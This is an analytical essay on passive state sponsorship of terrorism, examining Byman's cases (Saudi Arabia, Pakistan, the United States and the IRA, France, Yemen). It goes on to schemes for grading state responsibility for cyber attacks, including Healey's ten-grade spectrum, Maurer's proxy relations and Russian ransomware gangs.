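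A government usually suffers little for doing nothing, because inaction is hard to see. Foreign governments complain less about an unregulated charity than about a shipment of rifles, and the consequences grow only when an ally makes the issue a priority, as Britain did in the 1980s. Pakistan even benefited from its inaction. But this explanation is so flexible that it is hard to imagine a case that would contradict it. If a government did nothing, it presumably judged that acting would do it more harm, and an investigator who knows the outcome will always be able to find that harm. The theory would explain inaction only if someone measured the likely harm of each choice first and then checked what governments did.

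Incapacity is another cause, though not an independent one, because governments build police forces and financial regulators when they feel threatened or when others press them to. Pakistan made no effort to extend its authority over the tribal areas until after September 2001, and Saudi Arabia had similarly neglected financial oversight.

### Why the support fell

Passive support had declined in each case by the time Byman wrote in 2005. The factors he identifies were not all present each time.

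| Host | Pressure from an ally | Violence against the host | Opinion at home | Outcome by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | American, after September 2001 | Bombings in 2003 | Against attacks in the kingdom, but many still admired bin Laden | Crackdown, with some private money still flowing |
| Pakistan | American, after September 2001 | Attempts to kill Musharraf | Bin Laden still popular | Arrests of al-Qaeda leaders, patchy action on Kashmiri groups |
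| United States | British, strongest in the 1980s | None | Turned against IRA violence | Large-scale arms supply collapsed by the mid-1980s |

Pressure from an ally is the only factor that appears in every row. It may not be enough, since Saudi Arabia delayed its most serious measures until bombers attacked the kingdom. An attack on the host is not necessary, because the IRA never threatened the United States.

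The evidence about public opinion is mixed. Byman lists a change of popular sentiment in Saudi Arabia among the reasons for the decline, but he also says in the same article that al-Qaeda may have become more popular there than before September 2001. Almost half of the Saudis polled in early 2004 had a favourable view of bin Laden's sermons and rhetoric. People can applaud a preacher's denunciations of America and still want the police to catch men who set off bombs in Riyadh. If that happened, the government needed the public to turn only against attacks at home, not against al-Qaeda as a whole.

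In the American case, the sources disagree about the turning point. The Wilson Center's *Turning a Blind Eye*, a summary of a talk by Byman, dates it to the late 1980s, when the Irish government condemned the IRA and worked to undermine its support in the United States. His article says that the large-scale arms trade had collapsed by the mid-1980s, after the arrests. The arrests probably did more to stop the guns, while Dublin did more to change donors' minds. Irish-Americans distrusted London but felt warmly towards the republic, so they could not dismiss Dublin's condemnation as British propaganda. By the 1990s leading Irish-Americans were pressing the IRA's political allies to make peace.

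When the United States, a passive sponsor, began to enforce its laws, the IRA lost its American guns. The loss hurt the IRA and reduced its violence for a time, but also pushed it towards Libya, an active sponsor whose government was ready to supply weapons itself. Closing a private supply line therefore works best when no hostile government is willing to replace it.

### Pressing a friend

Threats of force are rarely credible against an ally. If the United States had bombed Saudi Arabia before 2001, it would have attacked a country that gave it military bases and helped keep oil prices stable. Byman adds that force would backfire even without such ties. American strikes on Libya in 1986 and Afghanistan in 1998 did little damage to the terrorists and made their hosts more determined to support them. The 1998 strikes also made bin Laden a hero to many Muslims. However, those hosts were active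 sponsors, so these cases are only indirect evidence of how a passive sponsor would react.

Pressure could also turn a passive sponsor into an active one, because its leaders often fear their own public more than a foreign government. Byman suggests, for example, that Musharraf might have strengthened his ties to the radicals if Washington had cut off aid. But none of the governments he studied reacted to pressure this way, and in 2001 Pakistan gave way to very strong pressure. The danger is plausible, but it is not a reason for an ally to apply no pressure.

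Embarrassment was surprisingly effective at pushing passive sponsors to act. The Saudi royal family hurried to appear cooperative when it was criticized after September 2001, and Reagan's officials disliked British complaints about the IRA while they were presenting themselves as tough on terrorism. Greece feared for the 2004 Olympics. Embarrassment was not sufficient anywhere, and in Pakistan it had no effect. It seems to work on governments that claim to oppose terrorism and care whether other countries believe them.

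A government that wants to embarrass an ally must be able to prove its charge, and passive sponsorship is harder to prove than arms shipments. Analysts have to establish what the ally is failing to do, and they often depend on information from the ally's own intelligence service, which may not know or may prefer to play the problem down. The Brookings Institution's *How To Win the War Against Terrorism* (2005), which summarises another of Byman's talks, adds that there is no agreed way to identify passive support. It gives the example of Chechnya, since it is hard to say when support for Chechen independence becomes encouragement of terrorism.

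If embarrassment fails, Byman would start with narrow penalties such as travel bans. The government under pressure should know exactly which conduct the penalty is for, and the penalty should end when the conduct does. He also pointed to a 1996 American law that lets the president name a country as "not cooperating fully" against terrorism, a lesser charge than sponsorship. The argument for starting small is that broad sanctions cause anger and may make the militants more popular. This is sensible, but none of his cases tests it. No travel ban changed a government's mind in any of them, and Pakistan changed its position because the United States could do it enormous harm or good.

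Help with capacity suits a government that has already decided to act against a group. Foreign experts can teach investigators to trace money, improve databases and advise on new laws, and foreign troops can train local forces or fight beside them. According to the Wilson Center, Byman considers even mediocre domestic intelligence better than the best foreign intelligence, which is a strong reason to fund a partner's service. The results will come slowly. Saudi Arabia had started so many new programmes with American help that it lacked the skilled people to run them, and Byman expected only modest results for many years. The same help could be wasted or even do harm where officials still sympathise with the group.

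Pressure on the government may achieve little if the public still supports the militants. Britain tried to sway Irish-American opinion as well as Washington, publicising the IRA's killings while showing that it would deal with peaceful nationalists. In Greece the widow of a murdered British defence attaché led a campaign that helped to damage November 17's romantic image. The speaker's credibility matters as much as the message. Byman thought that criticism from respected Muslim authorities would do more harm to al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia than anything the United States could say. According to the Brookings Institution, he also thought that the United States had worked hard to make itself look good and should try to make jihadists look bad as well, which asks less of a hostile audience.

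### Three cases and nothing to compare them with

Byman chose his cases for their variety: a monarchy, a military government and a democracy, with both jihadist and nationalist groups. This makes it less likely that the causes he finds are specific to one region or type of regime. But every government in the study was a passive sponsor, so the comparison cannot show that these factors cause passive sponsorship. Domestic sympathy, a low sense of threat and few penalties for inaction might be just as common among governments that cracked down at once. Greece adds variety but doesn't solve this problem, because it is another passive sponsor.

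The Irish Republic would make a good comparison, because sympathy for the Catholics of Northern Ireland was presumably at least as strong there as in Boston. Yet the Irish government firmly rejected the IRA, which it saw as an embarrassment that harmed the prospects for peace. This suggests that sympathy does not lead to passive support when the violence is close enough to hurt the host, which would favour Byman's point about threat over his point about sympathy. A single comparison cannot settle the matter. A proper test would take every country with a sizeable community that favoured some armed group abroad, and record how much threat and pressure its government faced before looking at what the government did. Byman's own examples, such as Canada and Britain with the Tamil Tigers, could supply several of the countries.

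Support fell in every case, so the study also contains no government that faced the same pressure and held out. Pakistan comes nearest, since it turned on al-Qaeda but kept protecting the Kashmiri groups. The same ally pressed the same government over both, but the groups differed in their value to Pakistan's rivalry with India and in the danger they posed to Musharraf himself. This contrast within one country is better evidence for Byman's account than the similarity among the three countries, although it rests on a single example.

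## Toleration, ignorance and incapacity: where sponsorship ends

In the 1980s the Basque separatist group ETA was fighting Spain and had a refuge in France. Spain hunted ETA for years without defeating it, while France let it operate. Byman excludes Spain from passive sponsorship because it tried to stop the group, but lists France among the states that tolerated terrorists.

Toleration amounts to passive sponsorship only if the group gained real support from being left alone and the state could have stopped it or chose not to become able to. ETA clearly gained a lot from having a refuge beyond the reach of the Spanish police. It is less clear what the Mujahedin-e Khalq gained when the United States let its umbrella group lobby there until 1997. Lobbying may win a movement friends, but unless it also brought in money or recruits, the United States tolerated the Mujahedin-e Khalq without sponsoring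 it.

Writers on terrorism disagree about how "state-tolerated" relates to "state-sponsored" and "state-supported". INSS treats toleration as passive support, which it says states give because intervening would be a burden or because silence serves their political agenda. ICT, another Israeli institute, distinguishes states that set up "puppet" groups from states that sponsored or supported existing ones, and both kinds of state play an active part. A Washington Institute lecture on terrorist financing (2005) puts "full-fledged" sponsors such as Syria and Iran beside states that "facilitate" terrorism. Its examples of states outside the official American list range from Pakistan, which armed militants, to Lebanon, which was too weak to disarm them.

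Byman uses "toleration" in two ways. In his February 2005 study he writes of countries that "passively supported, or at least tolerated" terrorism, which makes toleration a lesser charge than passive support. In his 2008 paper, "knowing toleration" is a type of passive sponsorship, and he says that in such cases the regime wants the group to flourish. It is safer to use "tolerated" only for the state's conduct, and to say separately what the group gained and what the state could have done.

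### Havens given and havens left

Under Byman's 2005 definitions, an active sponsor may provide sanctuary, and a passive sponsor may knowingly let a group enjoy it. INSS similarly counts a safe haven after an attack as operational aid, but counts training on a state's territory as passive support if the state only looks away. The State Department's definition of a safe haven, which Byman adopts in 2008, covers places where terrorists are fairly secure because the government lacks capacity, will or both. That definition is useful for mapping safe havens, but not for determining whether anyone gave the terrorists their security.

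A state gives a group a haven when it acts to make the place safe for the group. According to the Washington Institute, Syrian officials met Palestinian recruits at the Jordanian border, checked their papers without stamping them, escorted them to training camps and later took them back. The Taliban gave al-Qaeda a haven by remaining loyal to it when the United States threatened to overthrow the Taliban regime. A state leaves a group a haven when its officials do none of this and only fail to make arrests.

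France was a borderline case of sponsorship. Jeremy Shapiro and Bénédicte Suzan, in *The French Experience of Counter-terrorism* (2003), describe what they call the sanctuary doctrine, which French governments followed before the 1980s and were slow to give up. Foreign groups could operate in France with impunity as long as they did not attack targets in France or French interests abroad. This arrangement required French leaders to stay in secret contact with the groups. Wieviorka (1991), in *France Faced With Terrorism*, found that French policy followed the doctrine whenever possible.

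An understanding of this kind gives a group more than neglect does. A group that the police have merely overlooked must expect a raid at any time, whereas one that the government has promised not to raid can rent offices and bring in its leaders. Only the government can offer that security, so the haven is a form of support even though no money changes hands. On this reasoning France was an active sponsor of any group with which it had such an understanding, which is a harsher grade than Byman's. The evidence of an understanding is better for some groups than for others. Shapiro and Suzan write that the doctrine kept the PLO fairly quiet within France, which suggests a bargain that both sides kept. For ETA they report only that France sheltered it and that Spain objected.

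Although every government that decides to stand aside could be said to have granted immunity, this rule leaves room for the passive grade because most passive sponsors promise nothing, and the group has to guess how long it will be left alone. Tacit understandings fall in between, and the test for them is what happens when somebody tries to close the haven. If a police chief opens an investigation and a minister calls it off, the government is protecting the group, whereas if no police chief ever opens one, the government is probably only leaving the group alone.

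Passive sponsorship may be too mild a grade for Syria's conduct after the invasion of Iraq. A Washington Institute lecture reports that in September 2003 the occupation authorities in Iraq held 248 fighters, of whom 123 had come from Syria, and that some captured jihadists carried travel documents issued in Syria. An unguarded border could explain the numbers, but if Syrian officials issued the documents knowing their purpose, Syria had moved from standing aside to helping. The lecture doesn't say who issued them or why, and it argues for more American pressure on Syria, so its account is a reason to look further, not proof.

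### What a government did not know

Byman excludes Indonesia before 2001 because a government cannot knowingly allow something it has not noticed. But whether ignorance excuses a government depends on why it didn't notice.

Three governments might all be unaware that a charity in their capital is buying detonators. The first has had no hint of it. The second has received two letters from a neighbour's police and left them unopened. In the third, the president has told his intelligence chief never to mention the charity. Read literally, none of the three acts "knowingly" under Byman's definition, but only the first is innocent. The president has decided to let the charity carry on whatever it is doing, and he does so by keeping himself ignorant. The second government may have left the letters unopened out of laziness, which deserves some blame but falls short of a decision to look away.

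Pakistan had a similar arrangement with a political party. President Musharraf's government relied on the JUI-F, a religious party that openly backed the Taliban, and gave it a large role in governing Baluchistan. The party used provincial money for its radical religious schools. Byman thinks that leaving the "dirty work" to the party gave the government some deniability. Musharraf's ministers may not have known which fighters the party helped, but they knew what sort of help it gave, which is enough for the charge.

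Byman's 2008 list treats "unconcern or ignorance" as a single type of passive sponsorship, but the two should be separated. His example is Canada, which let the Canadian branch of the Tamil Tigers raise money partly because it did not regard them as a true threat. Canada knew about the fundraising but was unconcerned, because the people the Tigers killed were mostly in Sri Lanka. A government that knows of the activity and doesn't care about the victims meets the knowledge condition as fully as one that wants them dead, though it deserves less blame.

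Germany's inaction before September 2001 is harder to classify. Byman opens his 2005 article with it as an example of what he calls passive sponsorship, but his definition requires knowledge, and he does not say what German officials knew.

Germany easily meets the other conditions. Al-Qaeda gained a great deal, including the Hamburg cell that supplied pilots for the September 11 attacks. The German police were also capable. They later broke up the Tawhid network, which was obtaining false papers for al-Qaeda fugitives and had only begun to plan attacks in Germany. The grade therefore depends on what officials knew. If they knew that men in Hamburg were recruiting for al-Qaeda and thought it unimportant, Germany was a passive sponsor at the low end. If they knew only that some mosques attracted radicals, it was an unaware host like Indonesia. The longer 2008 list would make Germany a passive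 sponsor either way, since it includes ignorance.

Outsiders rarely see a government's files, so they infer what it knew from what it could find out. The Washington Institute argues that two al-Qaeda commanders who directed recruiters in Italy must have lived in Syria with the authorities' knowledge, because an undemocratic state closely watches activism of any kind. In 2006 an American official made a similar argument about Venezuela, where Colombian guerrillas sheltered, saying he found it hard to believe that the government was "unaware of, or helpless to prevent" what they did. His inference is weaker because the border runs through rugged country where smuggling has always been a problem. Other evidence against Venezuela included guerrilla weapons from its military stocks and captured documents suggesting that it was funding the guerrillas. If the documents were accurate, Venezuela was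 an active sponsor, and the question of ignorance no longer matters.

This inference is harsher on police states than on free ones, which is fair as far as it goes, since a government that reads everyone's mail cannot credibly claim that it missed a training camp. But it should not become a general demand that governments know everything. According to the Wilson Center, Byman wanted a new legal consensus that would put the burden on governments to know what occurs on their territory. Taken strictly, that would reward the states that spy most on their own people. A more modest rule is that a government must follow up a credible warning, whether it comes from a foreign police force, a bank or its own officials. Under that rule, leaving the letters unopened was culpable, but Indonesia was not at fault unless someone had warned it.

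### What a government could not do

Spain's exclusion is easy to defend, because a definition that required success in stopping terrorists would make ETA's main victim a sponsor. The case for excluding Lebanon, which tried and failed to subdue its Palestinian militants, is nearly as strong. Byman also excludes remote parts of Indonesia, where geography and weak local government explain the terrorists' presence. These states lacked the means to stop the terrorists, and nothing suggests that they were content to lack them.

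Yemen's failure to stop jihadists came partly from weakness and partly from choice. The government had never firmly controlled much of the country, and some of the tribes that ran those areas sympathised with the jihadists. It made important arrests, and when 23 jihadists escaped from prison, including leading figures in the attack on the American warship *Cole*, it recaptured or killed some of them. But members of its main counterterrorism force had apparently helped the prisoners escape, and two analysts whom Byman quotes described a "tacit non-aggression pact" between the government and al-Qaeda in Yemen from 2003. Many men who had passed through Yemen's re-education programme reportedly went on to fight American forces in Iraq.

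Yemen's weakness may explain why it could not defeat the jihadists at home, but not why the government was harder on those who attacked Yemen than on those who operated abroad, since it had the same police and prisons for both. Saudi Arabia showed the same pattern after its crackdown. Byman found that by 2008 it strongly opposed al-Qaeda's operations against the kingdom but was less aggressive about operations elsewhere, such as in Iraq, and that its efforts against fundraising also focused on activities at home. A government's claim of incapacity is much less believable when its effort depends on the victims' nationality.

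### When the law forbids it

A government with capable police may still say that its own law prevents them from acting, as American officials could say about some of the IRA's supporters. Byman accepts this as a form of incapacity.

A state's plea that its law prevented it from acting is weak because states write their own laws. During the wave of bombings in Paris in 1986, the French government extended the time that police could hold a terrorist suspect without charge from 24 hours to four days. It also authorised random identity checks and began to require visas from almost all visitors from outside the European Community. If a state can change its law within months when its own capital is bombed, that law was not much of an obstacle to acting earlier, when the attacks were in other countries.

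A state need not change every law that shelters a militant. A country that refuses to imprison people for praising a foreign rebellion protects everyone's freedom to argue about foreign policy, including that of people who think the rebels are murderers. Legal incapacity is therefore a good excuse for tolerating speech. It is a weaker excuse for tolerating fundraising, because a state can require charities to publish accounts without silencing anyone. It also excuses officials more readily than it excuses the state, because a police chief who obeys a court order cannot act, but the legislature could change the law.

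When a state claims that its own laws prevent it from acting against a group, outsiders can check whether the claim is sincere by looking at how the state treats other groups. If prosecutors pursue the fundraisers of one violent movement but cite freedom of association for another, the law is not the reason. Even when the claim is sincere, a state's own legislation is a much weaker excuse under international law.

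### Choosing not to build the means

Byman's definition puts a state that could have stopped the support in the same grade as a state that chose not to become able to stop it. In the summary of his chapter on passive sponsors he writes that a failure to act can be "almost as damning as supporting the wrong side", but he doesn't argue separately that a failure to build the means is as bad as a failure to use them. An argument for it would run like this:

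1. A state that knows others are using its territory to support killings abroad, and could stop them at an acceptable cost, is to blame if it does not.
2. Its power to stop them comes largely from its own earlier decisions about money, training and law.
3. If it foresaw the killings when it made those decisions, and could have built the means at an acceptable cost, it faced the same choice then that a state with the means faces now.
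4. Making the choice earlier does not make it less blameworthy.

A state that chose not to build the means to stop what others do on its territory is therefore as much to blame as one that has the means and doesn't use them.

France is good evidence that a state's power comes from its earlier decisions. In October 1980 a bomb outside a synagogue in the Rue Copernic in Paris killed four passers-by. The authorities at first blamed neo-Nazis, but in the following weeks investigators found that the bombers were Middle Eastern terrorists. One agent said that in 1981 the domestic intelligence service had "only the most derisory means" against international terrorism. Shapiro and Suzan trace the neglect partly to the sanctuary doctrine, which makes sense, because a government that intends to leave terrorists alone has little reason to track them. After bombings killed 11 people in 1986, the government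 decided to build up its ability to fight terrorism. In December 1999 American officials caught an Algerian, Ahmed Ressam, at the Canadian border with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. French investigators had been tracking him and his associates for more than three years.

The claim that timing makes no difference is more doubtful. Compare a shipowner who sells the lifeboats to save money with a captain who has lifeboats and refuses to lower them. Most people would think the captain worse, but the captain can see people drowning, whereas the owner knew only that ships sometimes sink. If someone had told the owner that this ship would sink on this voyage, it would be hard to find any moral difference between them. A state's blame therefore depends on how much it foresaw, and the argument is only as strong as its premise about foresight. Governments usually know less when they set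 a budget than when a militant is already raising money in their capital, so choosing not to build the capacity to act is usually less blameworthy than choosing not to act.

The main objection to counting a lack of capacity as passive sponsorship is that every government lacks the means to stop some harm it could have foreseen. If that makes a government a passive sponsor, every government is one and the grade is useless. Byman invites this objection when he writes that "the presumption should be on governments to do all that they can do", because a government that did everything it could against terrorism would have nothing left for hospitals or for policing ordinary crime.

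A state has to build only the capacity that the likelihood and severity of the harm justify. Suppose that a unit to trace terrorist money would cost $5 million a year and prevent a tenth of a group's killings. If the government has good evidence that a group which kills 100 people a year abroad is raising money on its territory, the unit would save ten lives a year at $500,000 each, and refusing to pay for it is hard to excuse. If the government has no such evidence, and puts the chance that such a group is present at one in a hundred, the unit would save on average one life every ten years, at $50 million, and a reasonable government could spend the money elsewhere. But if the group would kill 10,000 people a year, even a one-in-a-hundred chance makes the expected cost $500,000 per life again.

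The figures are invented, and real governments rarely have good ones. The last calculation is the easiest to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use it to justify any expense. A tiny probability should therefore count only if there is some evidence for it. The sum also assumes that a government values foreign lives as much as its own citizens', which few do. Even a government that gave foreigners a tenth of the weight would find $5 million per life a reasonable price in a rich country, though perhaps not in a poor one. The cost is also often smaller than it looks, because the same investigators can catch tax evaders and drug traffickers, so only part of their pay goes toward stopping terrorists.

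France could not have raised the objection in the early 1980s. It had plenty of notice, since it was in touch with the groups and their enemies were complaining. It could also have fixed part of the problem by getting its police and intelligence services to share their files, which would have taken political effort but not much other sacrifice. At least seven police services in four ministries dealt with terrorism, and they rarely met and often misled each other. In 1981 the interior minister refused, in front of the prime minister, to share intelligence about terrorism with the foreign intelligence service, which he called "a nest of Soviet spies".

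## Finer scales: ten grades for cyber attacks and other schemes

France in the early 1980s at least knew which foreign groups it was sheltering. In a cyber attack, the host state may know nothing until the victim complains, because attackers work through computers they have infected in other countries. When Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of central Tallinn in 2007, pro-Russian hackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites with junk traffic from 178 countries. Of the governments Estonia asked for help, only Russia's refused. Most of the other governments were hosts only because someone had taken over poorly protected computers on their territory.

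Investigators of a cyber attack usually start by trying to identify the attacking machines and their owners, and they often fail. In *Beyond Attribution*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey (2012) called this habit "attribution fixation". He argued that a government choosing its response may care more about who is to blame than about who typed the commands, and that blame is easier to establish. He therefore proposed ten grades of state responsibility, which he had first published in 2011.

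| Grade | What the government does | Place among the four grades used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop an attack by third parties | Below all four, or a brief failure to stop |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop the attack | Failure to stop |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows of the attack and will not act | Passive sponsorship, or toleration short of it |
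| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy but leaves them in control | Passive or active, depending on whether encouragement counts as aid |
| 5. State-shaped | Gives some support to attackers who keep control | Active sponsorship |
| 6. State-coordinated | Coordinates the attackers, for instance by "suggesting" operational details | Active sponsorship |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs third parties to attack on its behalf | Active sponsorship |
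| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack | None, since the attackers are its own personnel |
| 9. State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control | None, since the act is its own |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and third parties together | Active sponsorship of the third parties; the rest is its own act |

Healey divides active sponsorship into at least three grades, which is useful when investigators can tell a government that pays hackers from one that picks their targets. But he has only one grade for knowing inaction, "state-ignored", which covers both a government that lets a gang of extortionists grow rich and one that overlooks three teenagers defacing websites. He has no grade for a government that never found out. He also doesn't distinguish a government that could not have built a competent cyber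 police from one that preferred not to. A state like Greece, which kept its police weak for decades, would therefore get the second most innocent grade as long as it cooperated when asked.

"State-encouraged" is the hardest grade to translate. Byman counted diplomatic backing and ideological direction as forms of aid, which suggests that a minister who praises hackers is helping them. The better reason to treat encouragement as help is that hackers who receive a minister's public praise can expect the police to leave them alone, much as the groups covered by France's sanctuary doctrine could.

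The scheme took time to catch on. Late in 2012, TaoSecurity Blog's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* recommended the paper but added that nobody seemed to be using its terms. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, a 2025 study from the European think tank Interface, relies on them. It calls an operation "state-backed" if its grade is state-encouraged or above. This excludes state-ignored attacks, and so most of what Byman calls passive sponsorship.

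### When a bystander becomes responsible

A later paper, Healey, in *When ‘Not My Problem’ Isn’t Enough*, explains how much a government should do about attacks that merely pass through its territory. He is concerned with political neutrality, which other governments and public opinion judge, and not with the legal kind. A state can lose it without launching anything, for example by hosting the chat rooms where attackers coordinate, by letting senior leaders cheer them on or by refusing requests for help. He names four criteria:

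- Severity. The more dangerous the attack, the more a bystander must do.
- Obviousness. A government has a stronger duty to stop attacks that are easy to see.
- Stoppability. It also has a stronger duty to stop attacks that are easy to block.
- Duration. One stray packet of data calls for less than a campaign that lasts months.

Severity and duration describe the harm, obviousness concerns what a government could have known, and stoppability concerns what the government could have done about the harm. The criteria thus treat knowledge and capacity as matters of degree rather than yes-or-no questions.

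Healey tests the grades on an invented conflict. Zendia orders its hackers to attack Ruritania using infected computers in several countries. Pollabia stops the attack traffic from its territory. Trissalia, a client of Zendia, says that it cannot trace the hackers, but when Ruritania's sympathisers strike back, it quickly finds those sympathisers and hands them over to Zendia. Floria tries to help but fails because it lacks technical skill and police. After the attacks disrupt traffic lights, medical records and electricity, leaving nearly 200 people dead or injured, Floria finds a heavy-handed way to stop them.

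Trissalia's excuse fails because, like Yemen and Saudi Arabia, it made an effort for some victims but not others. Healey concludes that Floria's incapacity lasted only while the attacks fell short of a catastrophe. If the heavy-handed method meant cutting off much of Floria's own internet, it would have been an absurd response to some defaced webpages but a reasonable one to a hospital without power. Whether Floria could have stopped the activity therefore depends on how much disruption it should have accepted to do so.

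Healey does not explain how to combine the criteria when they conflict, as they do for a severe attack that is almost impossible to detect. In his example, Ruritania complains little about slow, stealthy intrusions, which suggests that a bystander can have a good excuse when attacks are hard to notice. But those intrusions do little visible harm. A bystander who had credible warning of a stealthy attack on a power grid would have a much weaker excuse.

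Private companies own most of the internet, which also makes it harder to judge whether a government can stop an attack. Large network providers already ask one another to cut off floods of junk traffic, because carrying data that will never arrive wastes money. A government may therefore be able to stop an attack by phoning a company, but it may be unable to if the company refuses and the law doesn't let officials compel it.

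### Control, and the purpose behind support

In *Cyber Mercenaries*, Maurer (2018) sorts relations between states and hackers by how much control the state has. In delegation, the state hands tasks to a group and keeps effective control of it. In orchestration, it gives money, equipment or other support to a group that already shares its aims. In sanctioning, it knowingly lets a group carry on. Here "sanction" means to permit, though elsewhere in discussions of sponsorship it means to penalise.

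Sanctioning matches passive sponsorship fairly well. Delegation and orchestration together cover active sponsorship. Maurer separates the two by how much control the state has, while Byman asks only whether the government decided to help. In *Projecting Power*, a review of Maurer's book, Mannan (2020) says that Maurer matches delegation with the counterterrorism term "state-sponsored" and orchestration with "state-supported". This grading by control fits Iran and Hezbollah badly.

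Maurer uses the United States as his example of delegation. Its Cyber Command screens contractors, requires their employees to be citizens with top-secret clearance, forbids remote work and can have people arrested for leaking. Iran is his example of orchestration, because it recruited students who had been hacking on their own and gave them money. China moved through all three relations, from sanctioning in the 1990s to orchestration after 2003 and delegation under Xi Jinping.

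Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, doubts that ideology separates orchestration from delegation this neatly. American contractors must be citizens, which presumes some shared loyalty. American security firms voluntarily publish reports on Chinese and Russian hackers but hesitate to expose hackers on their own side, and he suggests this work could count as orchestration under Maurer's definitions. Control is probably a safer basis for the distinction, since a government can share a contractor's politics and still supervise it closely.

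The political scientist Belgin San-Akca studies rebels rather than hackers and separates intentional from de facto support. Support is intentional when a government sets up the channels for it, and de facto when rebels get what they need in a foreign country whose government did not set out to provide it. In *States in Disguise*, San-Akca uses original data on 455 groups and the states they fight to argue that rebels choose their state allies as well as being chosen by them. A large number of militants in a country is therefore weak evidence that its government invited them.

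De facto support covers cases as different as the ignorance of Indonesia before 2001 and the deliberate blindness of a president who tells his spies not to report. Separating those cases in hundreds of conflicts would require evidence of what governments knew, which researchers usually have to infer from something visible, such as the presence of a camp. *Large-N Analysis in the Study of Conflict* (San-Akca 2019) discusses this reliance on proxy measures, observable stand-ins for what a researcher wants to measure. A simple division is easier to apply consistently to 455 groups, though it is too crude to judge any one government.

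### Russia and its ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the gangs that use it operate from Russia and mostly avoid Russian victims. Maurer quotes the cybercrime expert Misha Glenny as saying that Russian police and the FSB, the domestic security service, have a very good idea of what is going on but "don't care" as long as the fraud stays abroad. Maurer adds that Russia prosecuted hackers in only a few isolated cases.

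REvil, once among the most damaging gangs, is a more ambiguous case. The FSB arrested some of its members in January 2022 after an American request. In June 2025 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to five years, in a case that centred on stolen payment cards, but freed them at once because it counted their time in custody as the whole sentence. More than three years in detention is a real punishment, so Russia did not simply ignore REvil. But the raid also showed that the FSB could find such people when it wanted to, which undermines any claim that Russia is unable to act against the gangs it has left alone.

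The evidence about Evil Corp, another Russian gang, points to active help from the state. Britain's National Crime Agency said in October 2024 that, before 2019, Russian intelligence services had tasked the gang with cyber attacks and espionage against NATO countries. It also said that a former senior FSB official, the father-in-law of the gang's leader, had used his influence to protect its members from the Russian authorities. The agency published little of the underlying intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all of its claims.

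Chats leaked in February 2025 from a third gang, Black Basta, are weaker evidence. In them, the gang's leader claims that high officials helped him escape after his arrest in Armenia. He may have been boasting to his colleagues, and even if the story is true, an official who took a bribe was not carrying out his government's policy.

The schemes grade two kinds of gang as follows.

| Scheme | A gang that officials knowingly leave alone | A gang that does tasks for an intelligence service |
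|---|---|---|
| The four grades | Passive sponsorship | Active sponsorship |
| The ten-grade cyber spectrum | State-ignored | State-ordered |
| Control over proxies | Sanctioning | Delegation if the service controls the work, otherwise orchestration |
| Purpose of support | De facto | Intentional |
| Official lists of attacks | Criminal | Depends on whether officials trace the attack to the state |

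The last row refers to lists such as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, which puts 30 campaigns that the American government attributes to states beside 30 that it attributes to criminals. Such two-column lists don't show that some of the criminals had a government that chose not to arrest them.

Russia's dealings with Evil Corp need more than one grade. Russia was an active sponsor when the gang spied for an intelligence service. When the gang extorted money for itself, Russia may only have protected it, though if officials blocked investigations, they did more than ignore its crimes. Healey's grades allow for this because he applies them to individual attacks as well as to whole campaigns. Most accounts of "Russian ransomware" do not separate spying for the state from extortion for profit, so they either blame the Kremlin for every ransomware attack on a hospital or treat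 the gangs as ordinary thieves.

### One ladder or several

Grades form a single scale only if the measures behind them rise together. The four questions about decision, knowledge, capacity and aid have sixteen possible sets of yes-or-no answers. If the yeses always came in the same order, only five of these sets would occur, from no yeses to four, and an observer who knew the number of yeses would know which questions they answered. Social scientists call this a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman.

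Cases in the literature on terrorism do not fit the order of the grades. The diverted Saudi grants provided unintended aid, while Syria's inaction in 2003 was deliberate but involved no aid. The Taliban decided to help al-Qaeda but may not have been able to evict it.

Healey's spectrum has a similar problem. Its lower grades rank governments by their willingness to stop an attack, and its upper grades by how closely they take part in it. The two measures conflict at grades seven and eight. Healey places a government whose own officers black out a foreign city against orders above one that orders a gang to do it, even though only the second government chose the blackout. That makes sense if the question is whose personnel carried out the attack, but it is backwards as a ranking of intent.

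On Maurer's scale, moving towards more control can even be an improvement. He recommends that states control their hackers closely, because a government in control can stop an attack from escalating. Since the scale measures control, a lawful American contractor is at the top, while a gang that locks hospital computers may be at the bottom.

Two cyber attacks rank in one order by the state's intent and in the opposite order by their effect. Hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards gained access to the controls of a small dam near New York City, but could not have opened its gate, which had been disconnected for maintenance. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide, which American officials believed to be based in Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down its pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, for five days. President Biden said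 there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang.

| Measure | Iran and the dam | Russia and the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to help? | Yes | No evidence that it did |
| Did it know? | Yes | Probably of the gang, not necessarily of this attack |
| Could it have stopped the hackers? | Yes | Probably |
| Did its own aid reach them? | Yes | No evidence that it did |
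| What harm followed? | Almost none | Five days without a major fuel supply |

Iran is clearly worse by intent and Russia by effect, though part of the difference in effect is luck. If the dam's gate had been connected, the hackers might have been able to flood the land below, so ranking the attacks by the harm they risked would narrow or close the gap. But risk is harder to measure than harm, and the victims of the pipeline attack would reasonably object to a scale that ranked an attack with no effect above one that emptied their petrol stations.

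Interface uses both standards. It judges physical injury by its effects, whatever the operator intended, but for psychological harm it also considers whether the operation was designed to spread fear. The difference is defensible because a death is equally bad whether or not anyone intended it, while almost any disruption frightens somebody.

### A profile or a single grade

A table like the one above is a profile, which records each measure separately without adding them up. This is useful because different facts call for different responses. An American official looking at the Russian column would press Moscow to make arrests, and would gain nothing by demanding an end to payments that nobody has shown to exist. With a profile, a state can also get credit for partial change, as Byman hoped it would with his several lists. And investigators can be confident about one answer and doubtful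 about another, because the evidence is usually stronger for some answers than for others.

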